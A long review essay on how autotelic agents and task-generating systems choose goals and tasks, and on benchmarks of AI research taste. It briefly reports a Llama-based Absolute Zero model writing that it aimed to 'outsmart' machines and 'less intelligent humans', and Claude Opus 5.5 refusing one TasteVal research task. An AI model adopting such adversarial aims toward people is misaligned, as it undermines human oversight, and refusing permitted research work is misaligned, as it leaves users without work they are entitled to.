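Suppose a simulated robot arm faces a red, a blue and a green block. It observes the scene, generates or looks up some candidate goals, selects one, such as putting the red block on the blue one, and then acts. Its policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, also takes the goal as an input, so the arm moves differently in the same scene when its goal changes. Researchers call this goal-conditioned learning.

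The arm misses, and the red block lands on the green one. The reward function for the chosen goal gives this attempt a 0. But the same movements would have achieved the goal of putting the red block on the green one, so the agent relabels the attempt with that goal and gives it a 1. This step, called hindsight relabelling, lets the agent learn from failures, and Colas and colleagues say it dramatically increases how much an agent learns from each attempt.

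Finally, the agent updates its policy with the new results. More advanced agents also update their goal representations, their reward function and their rule for selecting goals. Then the loop starts again.

### Choosing what to practise

An agent with thousands of possible goals wastes most of its time if it picks them at random, because many are too easy or impossible. A common solution is to practise the goals on which the agent is improving. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress on a goal as the increase in the agent's chance of success after further practice. Nobody can measure a future increase, so they use the recent change instead:

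progress = |current success rate − earlier success rate|

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a skill that the agent is losing counts as much as one that it is gaining, and the agent goes back to practise it. The agent then selects each goal in proportion to its progress. For three invented goals, the rule gives:

| Goal | Earlier success | Current success | Progress | Share of practice |
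|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 4% |
| Lift the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Build a tower of three | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 96% |

The agent spends nearly all its time on the tower. A share of exactly zero for the table is risky because the agent would never find out if the table became liftable. Gaven and colleagues therefore have their agent choose goals completely at random 100% of the time at first, falling to 20%. At 20%, the shares in the example become about 10%, 7% and 84%.

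Noise can make this rule unreliable. A fourth goal might be to catch a ball from a machine that throws it within reach only half the time. The agent catches every ball it can reach, so its success rate stays at 0.5 however much it practises. An agent that favoured goals of medium difficulty would keep choosing this one. Colas and colleagues point out that using learning progress instead helps to avoid this problem, because the agent's true progress on the goal is zero.

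However, the agent has to estimate its success rates from a limited number of attempts. If it compares its last ten attempts with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average through chance alone. A difference that large would give the ball 41% of the practice, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Comparing the last 1,000 attempts with the previous 1,000 cuts the average error to about 0.018 and the ball's share to 6%, but the agent takes much longer to notice real progress.

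Noise can also hide progress. If the agent's true success rate on a hard goal rises from 2% to 8%, there is still a 35% chance that it fails all ten attempts both before and after the rise. Its measured progress would then be zero, the same as for lifting the table.

Even a perfect estimate of past progress can predict future progress poorly. A goal that went from 0.70 to 0.95 has made the same progress as the tower, 0.25, but has almost no room to improve. One system in the survey, DECSTR, multiplies progress by the current failure rate, which gives the tower a value of 0.14 and the nearly mastered goal 0.01.

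Estimating progress gets harder as the number of goals grows. Gaven and colleagues trained a small language model in Little-Zoo, a text world where an agent can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. They gave it 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal. About 80% of the goals were impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to grow plants. Only about 25 goals involved growing a carnivore in a scene where this was possible.

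The MAGELLAN method uses the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of the goal. Goals with similar meanings have similar internal representations, so one attempt updates the estimates for many goals. With MAGELLAN, the agent reached at least 90% success in all four categories of achievable goals, which no other method achieved without expert help. A method that sorted goals into groups defined by experts learned faster, partly because it could set aside all the impossible goals together.

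Learning progress is a reasonable way to organise practice, but it doesn't measure whether a skill is worth having. An agent guided by it would keep breaking plates as long as it was getting better at breaking them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the word "autotely" for a more demanding ability, the human ability to consciously form goals from a personal system of values. By that definition, an agent that follows a designer's formula for progress can schedule its practice but has no values of its own to form goals from.

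### Where the goals come from

The simplest source of new goals is the agent's own past. Some agents store the situations they have reached and later try to return to them. Others train a second network to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The network can then generate new embeddings that represent target images, and the reward function measures how close the agent gets. Colas and colleagues note that both methods keep the agent's goals within the range of what it has already experienced.

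The designer's description of the world also limits which goals an agent can adopt. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025), in most reinforcement learning a task designer decides in advance which features of a situation the agent will represent. The paper argues that goals and representations should develop together. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all routes as the same, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. An agent whose designer left cafés out of its representation could never adopt the goal of getting coffee on the way.

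Agents can use language to describe things that have never happened. An early example was IMAGINE, the agent described in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020). It moved around a simple two-dimensional world while a simulated partner described what it had done, in phrases such as "grasp red lion". If the agent also heard "grow red lion", it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it could turn "grasp green tree" into a new goal, "grow green tree".

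The partner had described animals growing but never plants. In this world, animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants need water. When the experimenters first asked for a plant to grow, the agent brought food and water equally often. It later began setting itself goals of growing things, including plants and furniture. It then brought plants water more often, because the reward function it had learned from the partner's descriptions already gave credit only for water when the goal was to grow a plant.

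IMAGINE could only recombine words it had heard. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) replaced this mechanism with an early version of ChatGPT. The paper's agent, LMA3, acted in a text-based kitchen. The language model suggested goals, described what the agent had achieved after each attempt, and judged whether it had succeeded. In 10,000 attempts, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, including "cook two red ingredients" and "waste food".

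The more complex goals were much less varied, since nearly all involved preparing a meal. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the kitchen. They also describe the language model as a crude stand-in for human culture, so many of LMA3's goals would be familiar to people. Giving the model 11 more elaborate examples of goals made its goals more varied, and the effect lasted, so the experimenters still influenced the agent's goals.

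MAGELLAN is newer than both, but its agent selects from existing goals instead of inventing them. The researchers wrote the rules that define every goal in Little-Zoo, so MAGELLAN is better described as an advance in goal selection than in goal generation.

### Games that people invent

The goals in these systems are simpler than many that people set themselves. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) doubt that maximising a reward adequately describes every goal, including those of autotelic agents. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected goals from people and looked for a richer way to write them down. One of their examples is a man who set out to park in every space of his supermarket's car park.

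The researchers put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a game. They then translated 98 of these games by hand into short programs. Each program specifies what the player should do and how to score it, and some also specify how to set up the game or when it ends. A computer can run the program on a record of someone's play to calculate the score. The program therefore contains both parts of a goal, the description and the test of success.

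In the preprint *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), each game that participants created had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and include a scoring system. Participants who met these conditions earned a $2 bonus. The researchers left out six games that were unclear and two that were too complex to model. They also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal, such as doing well in school, as a program.

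Davidson and colleagues next built a model that generates new games. They made damaged copies of the human games by randomly replacing parts, then trained a scoring function based on 89 features to tell the originals from the copies. A search program repeatedly altered games and kept high-scoring ones of many different types. It produced 2,000 games, half of which scored higher than the median human game.

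A separate group of 100 people rated a sample of games on five-point scales without knowing which were human-made. For generated games of a type that somebody in the first group had also invented, there was no statistically significant difference in ratings from the human-made games on any of seven qualities, including fun and creativity. Raters scored the other generated games about 1.4 points less human-like and 1.0 point less fun to play than the human-made games.

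Some of the games in the second group make little sense. In one, the player has to throw golf balls into a bin and stack blocks, but loses four points for every ball that lands in the bin.

The success of the first group is less certain than it sounds. Raters often disagreed with one another. The human games scored 0.23 points higher on creativity, with a standard error of 0.31, so the true human advantage could still be more than half a point. Raters also tended to give lower creativity ratings to games that scored higher on the model's own scoring function. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the most typical games score highest on this function, which is unsurprising because it was trained to recognise human examples.

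This is still one of the most direct tests of goal generation, because people judged the goals themselves rather than how well an agent achieved them. It covers only playful goals, and the model never tries to play the games it generates. A follow-up, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), uses goal programs to study goal inference instead.

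### How experimenters' goals return at test time

Testing an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is easy because its designer knows what it was supposed to achieve. An autotelic agent might become good at things that nobody thought to test. In their survey, Colas and colleagues suggest several indirect measures, and the experimenter's own goals can enter each of them:

| Measure | What the experimenter does | Where the experimenter's goals can enter |
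|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Counts the situations or interactions that the agent reaches | Deciding which ones are interesting |
| Held-out goals | Tests the agent on goals kept out of its training | Writing the list of goals |
| Transfer | Trains the agent on a new task and measures how fast and how well it learns | Setting the new task |
| Robustness | Adds distractions, impossible goals or changes to the world | Deciding what the agent should still be able to do |

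Coverage depends least on the experimenter's goals, since they can measure how evenly an agent covers a maze without deciding which parts are important. Someone still has to choose to measure position rather than, say, the order in which the agent visits places. The survey also suggests examining an agent's internal representations and the order in which it learns, which can explain its behaviour but does not produce a simple ranking.

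An agent that generates its own goals may still be tested on goals chosen by experimenters, as LMA3 was. Colas and colleagues state that because the agent forms its own goals, there is "no objective evaluation set". They then wrote 69 goals by combining the agent's possible actions with the objects in the kitchen, such as slicing each ingredient and opening each container, and added the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook. They also wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. LMA3 never saw this list during training, while a comparison agent trained only on these goals.

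LMA3 reached a large fraction of the 69 goals. In some of its failures, it had performed the right actions but recorded them as achieving something else. The researchers therefore searched its stored attempts with their own labelling code, without letting it practise further. Its success rate was then 98%, compared with 100% for the agent trained on the list. The correction was fair, but it means the 98% depends on the researchers' labels for what LMA3 achieved rather than its own.

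Colas and colleagues call this test a "minimal requirement", and it makes sense as one. An agent that can't slice a potato after 10,000 attempts in a kitchen has probably not learned much. But LMA3 gets no credit for any of the thousands of other goals it set itself. An agent that had ignored food and become very good at hiding objects would have scored badly.

IMAGINE's test had a similar design. The experimenters defined 256 achievable goals and kept some out of the partner's descriptions. The agent succeeded on 76% of these held-out goals when it could imagine its own goals, compared with 51% when it could not. This is good evidence that inventing goals helps an agent learn, but the experimenters measured learning against their own list of goals.

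The weight given to each goal can also affect an agent's score. Gaven and colleagues averaged MAGELLAN's success over four categories of goals. Picking things up accounts for 80% of the achievable goals in Little-Zoo, and growing carnivores for 0.5%. An agent that could only pick things up would score 80% if every achievable goal counted equally, but 25% if every category did. The researchers, rather than the agent, chose to average over categories. This rewards an agent for learning the rare, difficult skills, which is probably what most researchers want.

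### Scores for the choosing itself

A few experiments measure how agents choose or invent goals. MAGELLAN provides the cleanest evidence on selection, because Gaven and colleagues kept the learner the same and changed only the method of picking goals. Any difference in final success must come from that method. They also measured how accurately each method predicted the agent's success on new goals. MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate record for each goal and had no information about new ones. Accurate predictions help an agent avoid goals it can't achieve, but they can't show which achievable goals are worthwhile.

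For IMAGINE, Colas and colleagues measured what fraction of the held-out goals the agent had invented and what fraction of its invented goals were achievable, which was 45%. When they lowered the achievable fraction by adding more impossible goals, imagination no longer helped with held-out goals, although the agent still explored more than one without imagination. The first measure rewards an agent for inventing the same goals as the experimenters, so an achievable goal outside their list of 256 could not improve the score.

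LMA3's tests came closer to judging a set of goals without a list. One measure grouped goals by their first word, usually a verb, and calculated how varied the groups were, using a formula that ecologists apply to species. If *p* is the fraction of goals in each group, then

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

An agent with 100 goals split evenly among the verbs "cook", "hide", "open" and "waste" has a diversity of 4. If 97 of the goals begin with "cook" and one with each of the other verbs, the diversity is about 1.2. The score helps detect an agent that keeps rewording one idea, but synonyms can inflate it, because "grab" and "pick up" count as different groups. It also treats goals to waste food the same as goals to cook it.

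Another measure counted the goals that one agent had discovered and no other agent had. The researchers then tested each agent on a sample of the others' unique goals. The language model judged whether the attempts succeeded, and in a check against human judgement it passed 9% of failed attempts and failed 9% of successful ones. The experimenters no longer supply the list of goals, but the score is still a success rate on goals from outside the agent being tested. An agent that invented only trivial goals would not lower its own score on this test, and would make the test easier for the other agents.

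## How do task-generating systems decide which tasks are worth setting?

The autotelic agents above mostly set goals within a small world that somebody else designed. A related kind of system writes new tasks, such as obstacle courses or programming puzzles, and uses them to train or test a solver. Researchers call the process open-ended learning when new tasks keep appearing without end. A computer can produce endless worthless tasks, such as adding ever longer pairs of numbers, so each system needs a rule for which tasks to keep.

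### The easiest task the solver can't do yet

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed searching for a new task and a better solver at the same time. A search program generates a task together with a modified version of the current solver. The task includes a procedure for checking whether a solver has succeeded. PowerPlay accepts the pair if the current solver fails the task and the modified solver succeeds at it and can still do every earlier task. The search then starts again from the modified solver.

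PowerPlay takes the first pair that passes, and it tries pairs with short descriptions and quick checks first. It therefore tends to add the unsolved task that takes the least computation to invent, solve and verify. Schmidhuber compares this tendency to that of infants, who prefer new tasks that are easy to learn. The new task can also be to do an old one faster or with less memory.

A new task that takes little computation can be pointless. In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) trained a small neural network to label points in a square as 0 or 1. Each invented task was to flip the label of one point. The boundary between the two labels was simple at first and became more crooked as PowerPlay ran out of easy exceptions. In another experiment, a network moved a small window around a photograph of Lugano and invented 67 new sequences of movements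 in eight hours on an ordinary PC. The networks kept learning without forgetting, but the labels and movements were of no use to anyone.

Schmidhuber hoped that skills learned this way would help with tasks that people set, but acknowledged that the skills could also slow the solver down. He suggested regularly inserting outside goals to push the system in a useful direction.

### Neither too easy nor too hard

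*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), uses a much narrower range of tasks and filters them by difficulty. Each task is an obstacle course that a simulated two-legged robot has to cross. POET starts with one flat course and maintains a collection of courses, each with its own neural network to control the robot.

Once a robot scores at least 200 on its course, which usually means it can reach the end, POET can make altered copies of that course, with changes such as wider gaps or higher stumps. It produces 512 candidates at a time, tests a controller on each, and discards those on which the controller scores below 50 or above 300. The algorithm prioritises courses that differ most from the existing ones. In the experiment, if too many courses passed the filter, those with lower scores were added first. Each controller then trains on its own course.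 From time to time, POET tests the controllers on one another's courses and replaces a course's controller if another performs better there.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this gradual process mattered by training new controllers directly on three hard courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed to count as a solution. The robots had learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. This is good evidence that the easier courses served as stepping stones, although the test favored POET by using courses it had already solved.

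POET varies only five features of a course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness. Every course rewards the robot for moving forward efficiently without falling, so POET generates new tasks but not new goals. Wang and colleagues, who developed POET, argue that a truly open-ended system would eventually have to change the reward function too.

### The gap between a strong and a weak solver

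Thresholds such as 50 and 300 make sense only for one scoring system. PAIRED, an algorithm from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), instead compares two agents, called the protagonist and the antagonist. A third program, the adversary, sets the details of an environment, and both agents play in it several times. The difference between their results is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

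regret = antagonist's payoff − protagonist's payoff

The adversary learns to design environments that increase this gap, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. With some invented payoffs for three mazes, the calculation looks like this:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit in plain view | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit behind a long detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

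The adversary would choose the detour, because the antagonist's success shows that the maze can be solved and the protagonist, having failed, still has something to learn. Regret is also low when luck decides the outcome. Two good catchers facing the ball machine described earlier would each catch about half the balls, so the regret would be close to zero and the adversary would have no reason to keep setting the task.

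However, regret can miss good tasks. True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible player, but PAIRED compares it only with the antagonist. If neither agent can solve a maze yet, its estimated regret is zero, even if a better player could solve it. The designers also set the payoffs, so the gap shows where the protagonist could earn more of what they reward.

### Puzzles that a language model sets itself

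*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. A single model acts as both a proposer, which writes puzzles about computer programs, and a solver, which answers them.

The proposer's prompt contains six of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. For most puzzles, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use banned modules or give different outputs on two runs. The solver then sees part of the puzzle and has to supply the rest: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits some examples. The computer checks the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. The model then learns from its rewards as both proposer and solver.

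The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To set the proposer's reward, the solver attempts the puzzle eight times. If *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and otherwise 1 − *s*

| Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |

Taken literally, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzle that the solver gets right at least once. One success in eight attempts, for example, gives a reward of 0.875. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say that puzzles of moderate difficulty receive the highest reward, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise describes rewards of this kind as peaking at intermediate success.

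The two accounts fit together once chance is included. If the solver's true probability of success is *p*, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, and the proposer then gets nothing. Its average reward is therefore

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

The average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when *p* is about 0.26. With 64 attempts instead of eight, it would peak when *p* is about 0.06. The number of attempts therefore affects not only cost but also how hard the puzzles are that earn the proposer the highest average reward.

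Like other rules that favour medium difficulty, the formula would keep rewarding puzzles that depend on luck, such as predicting a coin toss. Zhao and colleagues banned random programs to keep the checking simple, but the ban also excludes these puzzles.

Later systems reward the proposer for different things. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero rewards mathematical questions that leave the solver uncertain, and penalises repetition. Agent0 adds a reward for using tools. It has no answer key and treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so if most attempts contain the same mistake, the model practises it. SPICE takes its questions and reference answers from documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine to train agents that look things up, without human-written questions or answers.

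*CompassPlay* (2026) questions the focus on difficulty, because a puzzle at the right level may still teach the solver nothing useful. Training on a task shifts the model's internal numbers in a direction called the gradient. CompassPlay calculates the gradients for a proposed task and for a reference set of problems, then rewards the proposer according to the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

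Suppose a model had only two internal numbers and the reference gradient was (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) would have a cosine of 0.6 with the reference gradient, and one with gradient (0, 5) would have a cosine of 0. Both tasks would change the model by the same amount, but only the first would move it towards solving the reference problems.

For coding, the reference set is a fixed collection of outside problems with known solutions. CompassPlay never shows these problems to the proposer, which can write very different ones. But whoever picks the reference set decides what counts as progress, so the human goal is more explicit than in Absolute Zero, where the reward depends only on difficulty.

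### What a language model finds interesting

Another approach is to ask a language model which tasks are interesting. OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness") does this, as does the later OMNI-EPIC, which writes new training environments as code. What people find interesting is hard to put into a formula, but researchers hope that a model trained on human writing has absorbed a sense of it.

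*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) adapted OMNI's filter to evaluation. One model, the "scientist", writes tests for another, the "subject". The archive of tests starts with trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!". At each step, the scientist looks at some earlier tests and writes a new pair of tasks, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. If a task has no single right answer, GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) judges the response. The scientist can revise its tests after seeing how the subject does.

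GPT-4o then compares the new tests with the five most similar ones in the archive and decides whether they are "interestingly new". If they are, they join the archive. The subject attempts each test five times and passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time.

GPT-4o served as both scientist and subject in 5,000 rounds, which produced 1,330 accepted tests at a total cost of about $450. The tests covered puzzles, programming, law and creative writing, and about a fifth of new proposals were still passing the filter at the end. Some tests exposed odd failures. For example, when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o did not make the replacement.

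Human reviewers for Lu and colleagues considered 92.2% of the tests clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with GPT-4o's automated scores, which were slightly too generous. The disagreement was greatest on hard tests. As difficulty rose, the success rate fell steeply when people judged the answers but hardly changed when GPT-4o did. The reviewers may have made mistakes on hard tests too, but the automated scores are least trustworthy on these tests, which would be the most informative.

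The tasks also depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tests for GPT-4o, the same filter accepted 2,873 of them. They were more abstract and interdisciplinary than the tests GPT-4o wrote for itself, and included designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. Lu and colleagues found that repeated runs with GPT-4o in both roles produced similar kinds of tasks, and they call the result a "capability signature". They recommend using several scientists because this signature depends partly on the scientist.

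### Novel and learnable to whom?

Whether a task is interesting depends on the observer. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally define a system as open-ended, from an observer's perspective, if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. These artifacts could be obstacle courses, game strategies or the skills of an agent in training.

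The observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later artifact *T*′ that is harder to predict:

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always helps. For any *t*′ between *t* and *T*,

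E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Suppose someone has watched POET produce ten courses. If their average error in predicting the 50th course would be 5, and 8 for the 100th, the later course is more novel to them. If watching 40 courses would cut their error for the 50th from 5 to 3, they are also learning. An open-ended system would have to keep producing courses that are both novel and learnable in this sense.

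Neither novelty nor learnability is enough by itself. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned how the static behaves, because later screens are no harder to predict on average. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays novel, but it isn't learnable, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft, which is open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse or a superintelligent alien. The student could be surprised by the designs and also learn from them. The mouse might find the designs new but could never learn the principles behind them. The alien would understand everything and might find none of it new.

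What the observer tries to predict also matters. An observer who recorded only the direction POET's robots walked would see nothing new, because the reward always favours moving forward, but one who recorded their leg movements could see new techniques for a long time. Hughes and colleagues put this choice into the observer's error measure, and say that interesting features are those the observer decides are useful to learn about. They require the observer to fix the measure without knowing the system, so that nobody can tailor it to get the desired result.

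"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" calls the observer a "free parameter" of its definition of open-endedness and gives priority to humans, because the goal is systems whose products are valuable to people. This is a sensible choice for AI research, but it doesn't specify which humans. The paper considers the Go program AlphaGo open-ended because expert players found its moves surprising and could learn from them. Someone who didn't know the rules probably wouldn't be surprised by the moves or learn from them.

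The definition also suggests how to understand the rules for choosing tasks. Hughes and colleagues propose building a "proxy observer" into a system to guide it towards what the real observer would find novel and learnable. GPT-4o's filter is a proxy for human interest, and Absolute Zero's eight attempts are a proxy for what the solver can learn. A proxy can be wrong, so researchers still need an outside check on whether the tasks were worth setting.

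### Checking the results on other tasks

Counting new tasks, as in the PowerPlay and Automated Capability Discovery experiments, shows that a system is still generating them. The count is weak evidence that the tasks are valuable, because a more lenient filter would increase it.

Held-out tasks are a stronger check. AdA, an agent from 2023, learned in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand2, a successor to XLand. XLand2 allowed about 25 billion combinations of landscapes and games, and the training system favoured the tasks with the most potential for learning. According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA gradually came to handle a growing range of environments it had not trained on, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries.

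AdA's success on held-out tasks is evidence of general skill within XLand2, since it could not have memorised the answers. But those tasks came from the same designers as the training tasks, so this success doesn't show that the skills matter elsewhere. AdA also started to gain fewer new abilities after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of AdA's neural network, and call the system open-ended only on a scale of about a month.

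Language models are usually tested on standard benchmarks, which are goal-relative metrics that other people wrote. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and tested it on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. Its overall average rose from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model trained on human-selected problems. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, which is the most impressive part of the result because all its puzzles were about code, so it had not simply practised for the test.

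The size of the lead depends on how the scores are combined. The overall average gives coding and mathematics equal weight, so each coding test counts twice as much as each mathematics test. Giving all nine tests equal weight would cut the lead from 1.8 points to about 0.4.

The same kind of check is still used in *CompassPlay*, which reports average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a model that trained itself on coding tasks. Like the experimenters' lists of goals for LMA3 and IMAGINE, these benchmarks give no credit for valuable problems they don't cover.

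### What people still choose

Task-generating systems make some of the choices themselves. Absolute Zero generates its own puzzles, and the only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. When they started the system with programming problems from the LeetCode website instead, it did better on coding tests at first but levelled off at about the same point, and it did worse at mathematics. This suggests that the system did not need people to write individual tasks.

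PowerPlay and Automated Capability Discovery go further than POET by giving each new task its own test of success, so each task has both parts of a goal as Colas and colleagues define one. If goal generation only means producing a goal that was not on any list, these systems can do it.

But people still choose the kind of task. Absolute Zero prompts its model to write puzzles that need "deep algorithmic reasoning" and describes them as an IQ test. The programs must transform data in several steps, and the standards for a good puzzle include difficulty and creativity. Automated Capability Discovery similarly instructs its scientist to look for surprising abilities and failures, and to write tests that can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

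An experiment with the general-purpose version of the same Qwen model suggests how much these choices matter. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of Absolute Zero and measured the overall average again:

| Version | Overall average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Proposer follows its prompt but gets no training | 45.4 |
| Proposer never sees earlier puzzles | 43.8 |
| Only puzzles about predicting outputs | 43.3 |

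The model still made 5.6 of the 7.0 points of progress when the proposer was left untrained. Limiting the puzzles to one type reduced progress by 3.5 points, more than twice the loss from leaving the proposer untrained. The choices people made in writing the prompt and the puzzle format therefore seem to have mattered more than what the proposer learned about choosing puzzles. The evidence comes from only one small model, and the smaller differences could be partly noise. Two of the mathematics tests have only 30 questions each, so one extra correct answer on either raises the overall average by almost 0.3 points.

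Setting a rule for choosing tasks, instead of a list of tasks, also makes the results harder to predict. While designing a puzzle, a version of Absolute Zero based on Meta's Llama wrote that it aimed to "outsmart" both intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues found this concerning and concluded that such systems still need oversight, though the passage may only have been an exaggerated response to the request for a hard puzzle.

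The proposer cannot reject the rule itself. If it generated an excellent biology question instead of a code puzzle, the system could not run the question as a program, so it would count the proposal as a formatting error and give it −1, the lowest possible reward.

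## How well do AI models choose research problems?

Scientists have no rule like Absolute Zero's for accepting or rejecting each problem. They have to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results, and the ability to do this well is often called research taste. Researchers have tested AI models on this kind of goal selection more than any other, partly because science provides so much evidence to test them against. A tester can run the experiment that a model chose, ask experts what they would have chosen, or look up what other scientists went on to publish.

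Choosing problems well also matters in practice. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) points out that an AI agent can propose far more experiments than it can run, since training a single model can take from hours to decades of computing time. Deciding which directions to pursue then becomes the main way to speed up research.

Four benchmarks from the second half of 2026 test research taste. They leave different choices to the model, and their judges range from a scoring program to human experts, so their results are not directly comparable.

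### Designing experiments for a given problem

Of the studies in this section, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives the model the least choice. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its benchmark supplies the problem and tests only the other two. Its eight tasks cover work in AI development, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences.

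The model under test acts as a researcher who never writes code. It describes an experiment in words, a separate agent runs the experiment and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Claude Opus 4.8 always does the coding, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. After up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip, a program scores the final result.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and took the best attempt at each as the baseline. They then calculated

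compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a given result ÷ model's computing time to reach it

If the expert's final result took 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 1/4 on another average to 1.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The score comparison favors the experts, because the baseline is the best of about three people per task while the model's score is the average of six runs. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data instead of a failure, and limiting the comparison to the other seven tasks barely changes the result.

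A model gets a higher multiplier by matching the expert's result sooner, but not by exceeding it. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model search the literature for precedents to 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a truly new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this is not evidence that people were more inventive.

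Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, so the models had to guess what would score well, as they must infer the goal in ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt this version.

### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks a model which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The model being tested judges the proposals without trying either, and human safety researchers decide the right answer.

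Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5 and struggled to agree on which were better. At first, their preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. They estimate that other researchers agree with the official answer on 77% of these pairs. The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. For two proposals picked at random, experts might have no shared preference for a model to match.

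Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the official answer 60% of the time. Nearly all the others had scores statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Part of the gap comes from models focusing on how well a proposal answered its question. Baig and colleagues had told the researchers not to do this, and the models often did it despite seeing the same guidance. Fable 5 was right on 60% of all 92 pairs (about 55) and 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions (about 51), so it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points when the question was left out. They seem to have treated the question as a goal to satisfy, although their task was to judge which project was more worth doing. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the mistake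 is not surprising, because developers train models to follow instructions.

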